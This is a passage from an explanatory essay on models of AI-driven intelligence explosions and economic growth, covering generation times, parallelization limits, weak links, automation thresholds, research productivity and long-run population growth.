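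If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A stays finite, however large the gains. Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires generation times that shrink fast enough to have a finite total, and gains that add up to infinity. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on shrink fast enough, since they never total more than two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their total grows without limit.

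Neither requirement can make up for the other, but whether there is an asymptote depends almost entirely on how quickly the rounds get shorter. If the generation time shrinks as 1/n, where n counts the rounds, there is no asymptote even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If it shrinks as 1/n^1.01, there is an asymptote even if each round adds only 1/n to A.

A minimum training time therefore limits how fast progress can become. In the first worked case, if each doubling needs one training run and a run can never take less than a month, progress follows the original path for six doublings and then settles at one doubling a month. That is 4.5 times the starting pace, so progress never becomes ten times as fast. If the minimum is three months, about as long as some leading training runs take now, progress levels off at 1.5 times the starting pace and nine doublings take 29 months.

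These numbers depend on the assumption of one doubling per run. If each three-month run made software eight times as efficient, progress would again be 4.5 times as fast as at the start. Laboratories can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, and better algorithms can shorten the run. With eight times the training efficiency, a laboratory could repeat a 90-day run in about 11 days, but the new model would only be as good as the old one. To get a better model, the laboratory would have to use some of the saved time for a longer run.

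Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and sketches what might happen instead. Progress starts at a human pace and accelerates as AI shortens each generation. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. It finally levels off as the software approaches some limit.

This makes a vertical asymptote less likely, but progress could still be very fast without one. The asymptote matters because some changes of scale don't remove it. Whether growth in "intelligence" is faster than exponential can depend on whether researchers measure ability or its logarithm, as it did with chess ratings. But if a quantity reaches infinity on some date, its logarithm reaches infinity on the same date.

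Even then, a measure may become infinite while the system's abilities remain limited. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures, which becomes infinite if a system stops making mistakes on a fixed set of tasks, although its success rate has only risen to 100 per cent. Ord makes the same point about METR's time horizon, which could become infinite for an AI system that still lacked abilities METR's tasks do not test.

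Measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether a growth curve has a vertical asymptote. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. That is faster than exponential growth, but if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the curve would have no vertical asymptote.

### How many researchers can work at once

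The basic model accounts for duplication only through λ, which stays the same however many researchers there are, so doubling a staff of a billion speeds up progress by the same proportion as doubling a staff of ten. The economist Philip Trammell finds this implausible, and in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) he gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers work there, they cannot double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times.

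Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at one time. Better tools raise this ceiling. An accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents does something similar for AI research. Trammell calls these tools "parallelization technology" and thinks that in the past they usually improved fast enough that the supply of researchers limited progress more than the ceiling did. AI could make researchers plentiful so quickly that the ceiling becomes the more important limit.

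The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. In the first worked case, each doubling of A doubles the number of AI researchers. If it also at least doubles the ceiling, meaning the number who can usefully work at once, the result is the same. If it raises the ceiling by only 80 per cent, and the ceiling binds from the start, progress still accelerates but takes about 35 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17. At about 65 per cent, growth is exponential, and below that the growth rate falls over time. These outcomes correspond to Trammell's three cases, plus a fourth in which growth is slower than exponential.

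The ceiling in AI research has two sources. One is that each step of a training run needs the result of the previous step. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments in parallel, but they do not make a single chain of steps much faster. A laboratory also could not avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Trammell calculates that even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, a structure storing all the combinations with today's technology would be too large for light to cross within the age of the universe. The dependence of each step on the previous one is also a reason to expect a minimum generation time.

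The other source is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. They have some advantages over people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and read each other's experiment logs without years of training. Trammell thinks this could raise the ceiling sharply, but only once. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers might make later models more varied.

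Trammell still thinks automated research will probably bring a technological explosion, but argues that an r above 1 no longer proves it will, because nobody knows how fast the ceiling rises. An r below 1 still rules out an explosion when inputs are fixed. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested these equations mainly against growth of a few per cent a year, far from the conditions of an intelligence explosion.

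### Physical limits and better researchers

In the basic equation, ideas can keep getting harder to find without ever running out. But real software has some maximum efficiency on a given set of chips, so r must eventually fall below 1. Chan and colleagues and Forethought both accept this, but neither can say how far away the limit is. Something other than the laws of physics could set the limit. Ord suggests that progress might stop at the best possible neural network, which could be much worse than the best possible algorithm, or that a lack of training data might leave even a very intelligent system without certain skills.

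In the worked case, software has to become about 370 times as efficient for progress to become ten times as fast. If software could only ever become 100 times as efficient as it is today, progress could become at most six times as fast, and probably less, since improvements would presumably get harder well before that limit.

The model also assumes that enough weak AI researchers can always do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Yudkowsky's argument about chimpanzees is similar. Ord makes the related complaint that when A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion of labour and not of intelligence. He regards such a model as something like a lower bound,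 because AI could also use its research to become smarter, and would presumably do so when that helped more.

Forethought accounts for smarter AI by counting an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if it raises AI's total intellectual output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This makes L proportional to A by definition, but r is still hard to estimate. Existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how to convert a gain in training efficiency into a number of researchers.

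The conversion could determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. In the second worked case, where λ is 0.8 and β is 1, progress slows down because each doubling of A only doubles the workforce. Progress would accelerate if the laboratory instead used each doubling to build smarter researchers who did the work of at least 2.4 times as many old ones. If they did the work of less than twice as many, the laboratory would do better to run more copies of the old ones.

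## Economic models with tasks that AI cannot yet do

In the basic model, AI does all the research. In practice, AI systems will probably share the work with people for some years, both in research and in the rest of the economy. During that time, very fast progress on some tasks may barely raise total output.

### Baumol's effect

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described what happens when productivity rises quickly in some industries and hardly at all in others. Suppose people want manufactured goods and personal care in fixed proportions, and producing one unit of each takes 60 hours of factory work and 40 hours of care work. If factories become ten times as productive, the total falls from 100 hours to 46, so the same workforce can supply 2.2 times as much of both. Another tenfold increase in factory productivity reduces the total only to 40.6 hours and raises output by a further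 13 per cent. Care now takes up more than 98 per cent of working hours, so the economy can grow only about as fast as the productivity of care workers. Economists call this Baumol's effect, or the cost disease, because work whose productivity rises slowly keeps getting more expensive relative to everything else.

Computing seems to have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, note that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income earned by computers and other information technology fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, because prices fell faster than use grew. An elasticity of substitution below 1 would produce this result. The share had risen from 3.7 per cent during the late 1990s, presumably because firms were finding new uses for computers unusually fast.

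In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains why people did not become millions of times more productive when computers did. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links.

These models build on one that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published in 2019, in which production consists of many necessary tasks and machines take over more of them each year. Each takeover raises the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, but Baumol's effect lowers that share because whatever machines make gets cheaper. These two effects can roughly cancel out, so growth can stay steady through a century of automation. The model also allows explosive growth, for example if machines take over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

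### The value of free software

Jones and Tonetti ask how much output would rise if some tasks cost nothing at all. They split the economy's tasks into a group that becomes free, with output Y₁, and a group that stays the same, with output Y₀. Total output Y follows the same kind of formula as research effort, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ:

Y^ρ = a × Y₁^ρ + b × Y₀^ρ

The gain follows in four steps:

1. In a competitive economy, each term's share of the right-hand side equals that group's share of total costs. If the first group's cost share is s, the second term equals (1 − s) × Y^ρ.
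2. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. An unlimited supply of Y₁ therefore shrinks the first term to zero.
3. Only the second term is left, so the new level of output satisfies Y_new^ρ = (1 − s) × Y^ρ.
4. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives Y_new/Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. Output would double if the free tasks made up half of all costs, and rise tenfold if they made up 90 per cent.

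The 2 per cent covers only what software does now. AI that could write any program for free would presumably also take over tasks that people do today, and those tasks would count towards s. So Jones also considers a much larger case, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones calculates in the published version of his essay that making half of the economy's inputs free in this way would raise output by 19 per cent.

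That figure depends heavily on σ. The formula gives 19 per cent if σ is 0.2, a doubling if σ is 0.5 and an eightfold increase if σ is 0.75. Jones and Tonetti used 0.3 in the March 2026 version of their paper, based on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. The estimates in those studies are mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits because the firms could also change which tasks they gave to machines. The studies are decent evidence that σ is below 1 but weaker evidence for any exact value, and none of the firms studied had half of its tasks become free.

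### What happens when workers move

The formula also leaves Y₀ unchanged, as if everyone who used to do the free tasks stopped working, though many of them would look for other work. If half of the economy's workers and equipment are no longer needed for cognitive tasks, and all of them are just as useful elsewhere, the remaining tasks get twice the inputs. In general, the inputs to those tasks rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and so does output. Multiplying the two gains gives (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)), which matches the result Jones and Tonetti derive for workers who are equally productive at every task.

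| Share of costs that becomes free | Output if nobody moves, σ = 0.2 | Output once workers move, σ = 0.2 | Output if nobody moves, σ = 0.5 | Output once workers move, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.03 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 2.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 18 times | 10 times | 100 times |

Jones's 19 per cent therefore rises to about 140 per cent once everyone has moved, even with the same pessimistic σ. The actual figure should be somewhere between the two, because a programmer cannot rewire a house without training and some people would retire instead. But over several decades most workers can move, since new entrants can train for whatever is still scarce.

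These gains happen once, so their effect on growth depends on how long they take. A gain of 19 per cent spread over 30 years adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth. Spread over ten years, it adds about 1.8 points. US income per person has grown 2 per cent a year since 1870, so this would nearly double the growth rate. A gain of 140 per cent in ten years would add about 9 points. Conversable Economist expects changes of this kind to take a few decades, so it calls the likely effect modest, and adds that better health might matter more to people than the increase in output.

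### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use historical data to estimate how quickly machines take over tasks. The March 2026 version of their paper covers US private business from 1950 to 2023, along with agriculture and four other industries. Official statistics give output, labour, capital and the shares of income that go to labour and capital. But no agency counts the tasks that machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how many of them machines did in each decade. In private business, the estimated share of tasks done by machines rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, which means that machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

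They also have to assume that the tasks machines take over next use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks that people keep. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. A task that people do slowly uses a lot of labour and is also likely to suit a machine. The assumption increases the estimated effect of automation, because automating a task that employs many people frees many people for the remaining tasks.

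The accounting for private business then runs as follows:

1. Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 per cent a year.
2. As machines took over tasks, the same workers concentrated on fewer of them. With σ at 0.3, this accounts for at least 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 per cent a year.
3. That leaves at most −0.1 per cent a year for people getting better at the tasks they kept, together with all other sources of productivity growth.
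4. Total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain, still grew by 1.2 per cent a year. Since people hardly improved, machines must have improved at their own tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

In this model, automating a task adds to growth only as the machine keeps improving after the switch. The switch itself adds nothing, because a firm makes it when the machine becomes just as cheap as the worker. Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87 per cent of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if machines had improved just as quickly but had been confined to the tasks they already did that year.

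The weakest part of this analysis is ChatGPT's estimate of the speed of automation. If the true rate was half as high, the machines' lead over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the result disappears. The choice of σ matters less, since the share of growth lost is still at least 57 per cent with σ at 0.1. The headline figure for automation's share of past growth has also changed between versions. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, put it at around half.

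### Simulating the next decades

Jones and Tonetti then model a feedback loop in which ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks and raise output, and part of that output pays for research that produces more ideas. In one run of the model, machines improve as fast as they have in private business as a whole. In the other, a scenario Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere", all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The newest figures come from slides Jones presented on 1 May 2026.

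| | Past pattern continues | Moore's Law everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2040 | 2.3% a year | 13% a year |
| Income per person in 2040, compared with the old trend | 1.04 times | 3.2 times |

If the past pattern continues, income in 2060 is only 15 per cent above the old trend, and growth does not reach 3 per cent a year until late in the century. If Moore's Law held across the whole economy, growth would pass 7 per cent by 2030. This second simulation starts with growth of 4.7 per cent in 2020, more than twice the actual rate, so its dates are only illustrative.

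Each run has three versions, which differ in whether people keep any tasks forever. If people keep 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which they improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. In the third version, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the March paper's run based on the past pattern, the three paths look the same for 75 years, so whether people keep some tasks forever makes almost no difference to growth this century unless automation becomes much faster than it has been.

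The very long run is harder to predict. Jones and Tonetti combine all the feedback into one number, Φ, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. The March version of their paper puts Φ at 0.95 for the past pattern. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, economic growth would then settle at 0.95/0.05, or 19 per cent a year. If Φ were 0.90, it would settle at 9 per cent. The January version put Φ above 1, so small changes to the estimates can determine whether the model predicts an explosion. These changes have much less effect on the next few decades, because growth approaches its final rate very slowly.

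Jones concludes that growth "could indeed explode — but slowly". He points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 desert race that made them look feasible. He expects harm to arrive before the benefits, because someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software to hack a financial system long before AI has replaced electricians. He still thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

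### Objections to the slow paths

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts the model but disputes its speed of automation. It predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest run. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and reckons that Jones's calibration implies the 2040s or later. He thinks this difference in timing explains nearly all of the disagreement. He argues that once people are no longer the scarce input, things like energy will limit growth. He also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

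The model can produce explosive growth even with severe weak links, if AI removes them quickly enough. At the historical rate, machines would need about 40 years to take over half of the tasks that people do now. If they did so in ten years, moving workers onto the remaining tasks would by itself raise output by about 10 per cent a year at σ = 0.3, provided there were enough machines. If machines took over 90 per cent of the tasks people do now in ten years, this shift of workers would raise output by more than 30 per cent a year.

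The evidence for such a pace is thin, however. Bayesian Investor relies mostly on METR's time horizons and similar benchmarks, and asserts that the trend will carry over to physical work, but METR's tasks are done on a computer. Even once AI can do a physical task, firms have to buy the robots, install them and trust them before they do it across an economy.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a broader complaint. Economists expect little because they take weak links seriously, but he thinks their models contain nothing specific to AI, so optimists have no reason to change their minds. He suggests five changes to Jones and Tonetti's model:

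- Inventors could aim at the weak links. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, although the scarcest tasks should attract the most effort.
- AI research could have its own feedback loop. The model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot describe AI that improves AI.
- AI could change how research works, for example by helping scientists combine earlier findings. The model keeps the parameters of research at their past values.
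- AI could count as a digital workforce that grows with investment in AI, instead of as ordinary machinery.
- People and machines could share a task. If AI makes a nurse or an electrician more productive, it loosens a weak link without taking over the job.

Some of these would change less than they seem to. Inventors have always had a reason to automate expensive tasks, so the historical rate of automation already reflects their efforts. Digital workers are much like very productive machines, which the model already allows, so they would matter mainly if firms could add them much faster than they have added machines. The last point is stronger, because Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5 per cent a year for human improvement partly by introspection, and long-run growth depends on that rate if humans still do some tasks.

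Because the model lacks this feedback loop, it cannot represent a case in which AI software improves a thousandfold while general ideas grow at their usual pace. Its slow growth paths are therefore evidence about economic growth, but little evidence about whether AI progress itself will accelerate. Coey concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building them, and quotes the economists' saying that "it takes a model to beat a model".

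### A model with separate loops for software and chips

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu argued that AI could speed up growth about tenfold, partly because an economy can add AI workers much faster than it can raise people. In 2026, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out how much automation would be enough. They separate research on AI software, on chips, and in the rest of the economy, and let progress in each help the others.

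The difficulty parameter β is 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the wider economy, with the last value taken from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Doubling chip performance therefore makes the next proportional improvement only 15 per cent harder, whereas doubling productivity in the wider economy makes it almost nine times as hard.

A simplified version of the model shows how the loops combine. Suppose AI does a share f of the research in each field, and λ and σ are both 1:

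1. If the amount of AI labour rises by 1 per cent, research effort in a field rises by f per cent.
2. In the basic equation, that eventually raises the field's technology by f/β per cent.
3. Better software and better chips raise the amount of AI labour in the same proportion. Better technology elsewhere raises output, which pays for more machines to run AI on.
4. Adding the three effects gives the total that comes back from the original 1 per cent. If it is more than 1 per cent, each round is larger than the last and growth explodes.

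The condition is therefore:

f(software)/1 + f(hardware)/0.2 + f(economy)/3.1 > 1

If AI automates only hardware research, it has to do more than 20 per cent of it, because 0.2/0.2 is 1. If AI automates only software research, doing all of it reaches the threshold but does not cross it. If AI does the same share of research in all three fields, the threshold is about 16 per cent. It falls further if AI also does that share of ordinary production, since the extra output buys more AI. Assuming that capital earns a third of income and the economy reinvests a steady share of its output, the threshold becomes 13.4 per cent, which agrees with the 13 per cent that Davidson and colleagues give for automation everywhere.

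These numbers are strikingly low, but they refer to work that people do now. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines already did 81 per cent of the tasks in US business by 2023, and growth had not accelerated. An economy just above the threshold might also take decades to accelerate visibly, because much of the feedback depends on chips, and a better chip design has no effect until a factory can make it.

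### How fast automation must go when there are bottlenecks

The thresholds also assume that σ is 1, so that there are no bottlenecks. If σ is below 1, and AI does a share f of research tasks while people concentrate on the rest, research effort cannot exceed (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people could achieve alone. This is the same formula as the one for freed workers, applied to research.

If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks (σ) is 0.5, unlimited AI that could do 13 per cent of the tasks would raise research effort by at most 32 per cent, and AI that could do 20 per cent would raise it by at most 56 per cent. Either would speed up research only once, and ideas would keep getting harder to find, so no fixed share below 100 per cent can sustain an explosion.

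To sustain rapid software progress, AI would have to keep taking over tasks from people. If β and λ are both 1, research effort has to double every year for software quality to double every year. The share of tasks left to people then has to shrink by at least 29 per cent a year if σ is 0.5, and by at least 38 per cent if σ is 0.3. For software quality to double every six months, the human share has to halve every year if σ is 0.5. For progress to keep accelerating, the human share has to shrink at an ever faster rate. For software quality to become infinite by some date, AI would have to do every essential task by then.

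These rates are far higher than historical ones. Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks a year in US business, and 4.2 per cent in the computer industry. But AI research is a small field whose work is done almost entirely on computers, so its laboratories could plausibly automate much faster than hospitals or building firms. The calculation also treats only human labour as scarce, whereas a laboratory that had automated every task could still run short of compute for experiments.

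### Where the models part

*GATE* (2025), a simulator from the research institute Epoch AI, tries to predict the share of work that AI does, which Davidson and colleagues take as given in their thresholds. Anyone can run it with their own assumptions. In the model, investment in chips and algorithms increases the computing power effectively available to AI. This lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and funds more investment. Automation therefore speeds up when companies spend more on AI, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model it depends on a general stock of ideas whose effects match the record since 1950. GATE's approach requires a guess about how much computing power AI would need to do every task, because there is no historical record from which to estimate it.

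The largest disagreement is whether AI will automate work in the same way as earlier machines. Jones and Tonetti's slow path follows if automating one task usually helps little with the next, as with a combine harvester, which can't do bookkeeping. If one general system can learn most tasks, as Bayesian Investor expects, many weak links could disappear within a few years of one another, and the record since 1950 would be a poor guide to AI's effects.

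The value of σ matters most while some tasks still need people. If σ is 1, a modest amount of automation can start an explosion. If it is 0.3, almost all the benefit comes only after AI has taken over nearly all tasks, and then it comes quickly. A low σ can therefore make the early years of very capable AI look uneventful, even if the economy is heading for an explosion.

The models also differ in which feedback loops they include. Jones and Tonetti route all progress through the wider economy, where ideas rapidly get harder to find. Davidson and colleagues give software and chips their own feedback loops, and their result depends mostly on one number, the 0.2 for hardware. If that were 1, like the value for software, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from about 13 per cent to 29 per cent, and automating chip research alone would never cross it.

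## The record of past technologies and long-run growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) arrived at the same value of 0.2 from the history of computer chips. Many growth models assume that a constant number of researchers can keep improving a technology by a constant percentage each year. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption on chips, crops, medicines, individual firms and the whole US economy, and found that it was wrong in almost every case.

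They measure research productivity like this:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ effective number of researchers

If 100 researchers improve a product by 5 per cent a year, and it later takes 200 to achieve the same 5 per cent, research productivity has halved. Because productivity is measured here by percentage improvements, Bloom and colleagues say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper than "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"

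"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of university-educated men. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired. Weaker researchers earn less, so hiring them adds less to the total.

### Chips, crops and medicine

Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry kept up this pace only by increasing its research effort 18-fold, so research productivity halved about every ten years. Depending on whose spending is counted, productivity fell eightfold (the narrowest industry-wide count), 26-fold (the broadest) or almost 350-fold (Intel alone). The Intel figure is misleading because the company did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971.

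US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold from 1969 to 2009 while yield growth fell by more than half, so research productivity fell 52-fold. The fall is 12-fold if research on pests and weeds is included, but on that broader measure research productivity for cotton rose.

Drug companies' research effort rose ninefold from 1970, but the number of new drugs approved each year rose little. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues divide the years of life saved per 100,000 people by the number of published clinical trials. This ratio rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years per trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Ideas in a field may therefore get easier to find before they get harder, which is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from a few years of AI research.

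For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity as total factor productivity growth divided by research effort. This measure has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s. Most of the fall comes from a 23-fold rise in research effort, since growth slowed by less than half.

| Technology | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
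| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18 times | 18 times | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 23 times | 52 times | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Wheat, all crop research, 1969–2009 | 2 times | 3.8 times | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| US economy, since the 1930s | 23 times | 41 times | 3.4 | 0.29 |

The last column is 1/β because Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives a β of 3.1 for the economy, so r is about 0.32. Epoch AI repeated the estimate in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and got a median of 0.25.

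### Why both sides cite the chip industry

People who doubt an intelligence explosion can cite the 18-fold rise in research effort needed to keep chips improving at the same rate, while those who expect one can cite the r of 5 in the same row of the table. Both figures are correct. Research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year and chips improved by about 35 per cent a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. Research productivity fell quickly because the industry hired so many more researchers, but for a given improvement in the technology, the difficulty of finding new ideas rose less in chips than in almost any other case that Bloom and colleagues studied.

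Suppose the researchers had been software running on chips, and that a chip with twice as many transistors could run twice as many of them. Each doubling would have doubled the workforce while making the next doubling only 15 per cent harder. If the first doubling took 24 months, the second would take 14, the third 8 and the fourth between 4 and 5, and infinitely many doublings would take less than five years in total.

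The conclusion that r is above 1 is fairly robust. Counting only Intel's spending still gives an r of 2.6. If λ is 0.5 because researchers duplicate each other's work, β must be about 0.1 to fit the same record, and each doubling still takes only 76 per cent as long as the last. The assumption that transistors turn directly into research is weaker, because chip companies also need factories and trial production runs. No number of simulated engineers could have built a factory in a few weeks.

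Chips have also helped to improve chips. Engineers drew the layouts of early microprocessors by hand, whereas software now places and connects billions of transistors. Moore's Law did not accelerate, and the industry still had to expand its research effort. This is good evidence that machines can take over a large part of research without starting an explosion, as long as people still do other essential parts. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if machines did all of the research.

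With an r of about 0.3, most of the speed-up from adding researchers would fade by the time productivity had doubled. If the number of researchers in the US economy rose tenfold at once and stayed there, with β at 3.1 and no duplicated work, total factor productivity would at first grow by 15 per cent a year instead of 1.5. It would double in about 16 years instead of 46, but by then it would be growing by only 1.8 per cent a year. In chips, by contrast, the same tenfold increase would leave progress 8.7 times as fast as before even after the technology had doubled.

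AI could therefore accelerate one technology for a long time but the economy only temporarily. However, progress in one sector can speed up progress in others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy that fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, feedback between sectors produces a singularity within six years, even though ideas in the wider economy still get harder to find.

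### Disputes about the measure

Economists disagree about whether ideas have become harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending rose, and firms whose patenting grew faster continued to have faster productivity growth. But the growth that firms achieved apart from patents declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms may patent smaller ideas when the law or their competitors give them reason to.

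*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, measures how much research adds to manufacturing productivity, without relying on patents. It finds that these returns rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. It argues that growth stagnated anyway because new ideas increasingly make rivals' technologies obsolete, so each gain lasts for less time. If so, AI could produce many valuable inventions that mostly replace one another, and the economy would gain less than the inventors. This would matter less inside an AI laboratory, where a better training method that replaces the old one still produces a better model.

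Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, also describe problems with the inputs. A field may benefit from research that nobody counts as part of it. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, for example, but could not add up all the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. The newest researchers may also be less productive than the average, even after the adjustment for wages. In that case research effort rose less than the estimates imply, and r is higher. Other errors would make r lower. Economists infer total factor productivity from a model, for example, and part of the measured growth may have come from moving resources to better firms rather than from new ideas.

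These problems make the estimate of 0.3 for the whole economy quite uncertain. They are unlikely to lower the estimate for chips from 5 to below 1, because research effort would need to have grown more than five times as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimate.

### When growth rose with population

Growth did accelerate over most of human history. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains this with two assumptions:

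1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast.
2. Better technology lets the same land feed more people. Population rises until income per person is back at its old level.

Together these imply that a population's growth rate is proportional to its size. If a population of one billion grows by 0.6 per cent a year, a population of two billion should grow by 1.2 per cent. This is faster than exponential growth, and the population would reach infinity in a finite time.

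Kremer's population figures allow a simple check. If the model were exactly right, the last column below would not change.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.03% | 6.7% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.7% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.6% |
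| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The model fits the data from 1000 to 1960 surprisingly well for such a simple model, although the table leaves out some periods that fit poorly. Population did not grow in the 13th century, when the Mongols invaded much of Asia, and it shrank in the 14th, when the Black Death struck.

Kremer also compares societies that had no contact with each other. After the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The regions that started with more people had more advanced technology by 1500. This supports the idea that population drives invention, but with so few regions, differences in climate, crops and animals could explain much of the pattern.

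*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits a related model to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BC. The model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of possible futures. In the median case, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman does not take this literally, but he treats the conflict between the extrapolation and ordinary expectations as something to explain.

An older extrapolation has already failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve of the same kind to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and its growth is slowing.

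### How good are the ancient figures?

Kremer's early population figures are estimates, since nobody took a census in 5000 BC, or of the whole world in AD 1. He admits that his figures contain errors but sees little doubt that the rate of population growth rose over human history. That much seems right, because if the world's population had grown by even 0.1 per cent a year since 10,000 BC, it would have multiplied more than 100,000-fold, far more than it did.

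The exact shape of the curve is much less certain. Kremer estimates that population rose from 170 million in AD 1 to 265 million in 1000, while *The World at Six Billion*, a 1999 United Nations report, estimates that it rose from 300 million to 310 million. Annual growth over that millennium is more than ten times as high in Kremer's figures as in the UN's. The UN's figures look more like a long period of slow growth with a sharp rise towards the end than like steady acceleration.

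Estimates of ancient output are even weaker. Equitable Growth notes that the income estimates Angus Maddison published in 1995, a standard source, begin in 1820. For the distant past, researchers mostly have to multiply an uncertain population by an assumed income per person. A close fit to the ancient observations is therefore only weak evidence for Roodman's model.

### Why the acceleration ended

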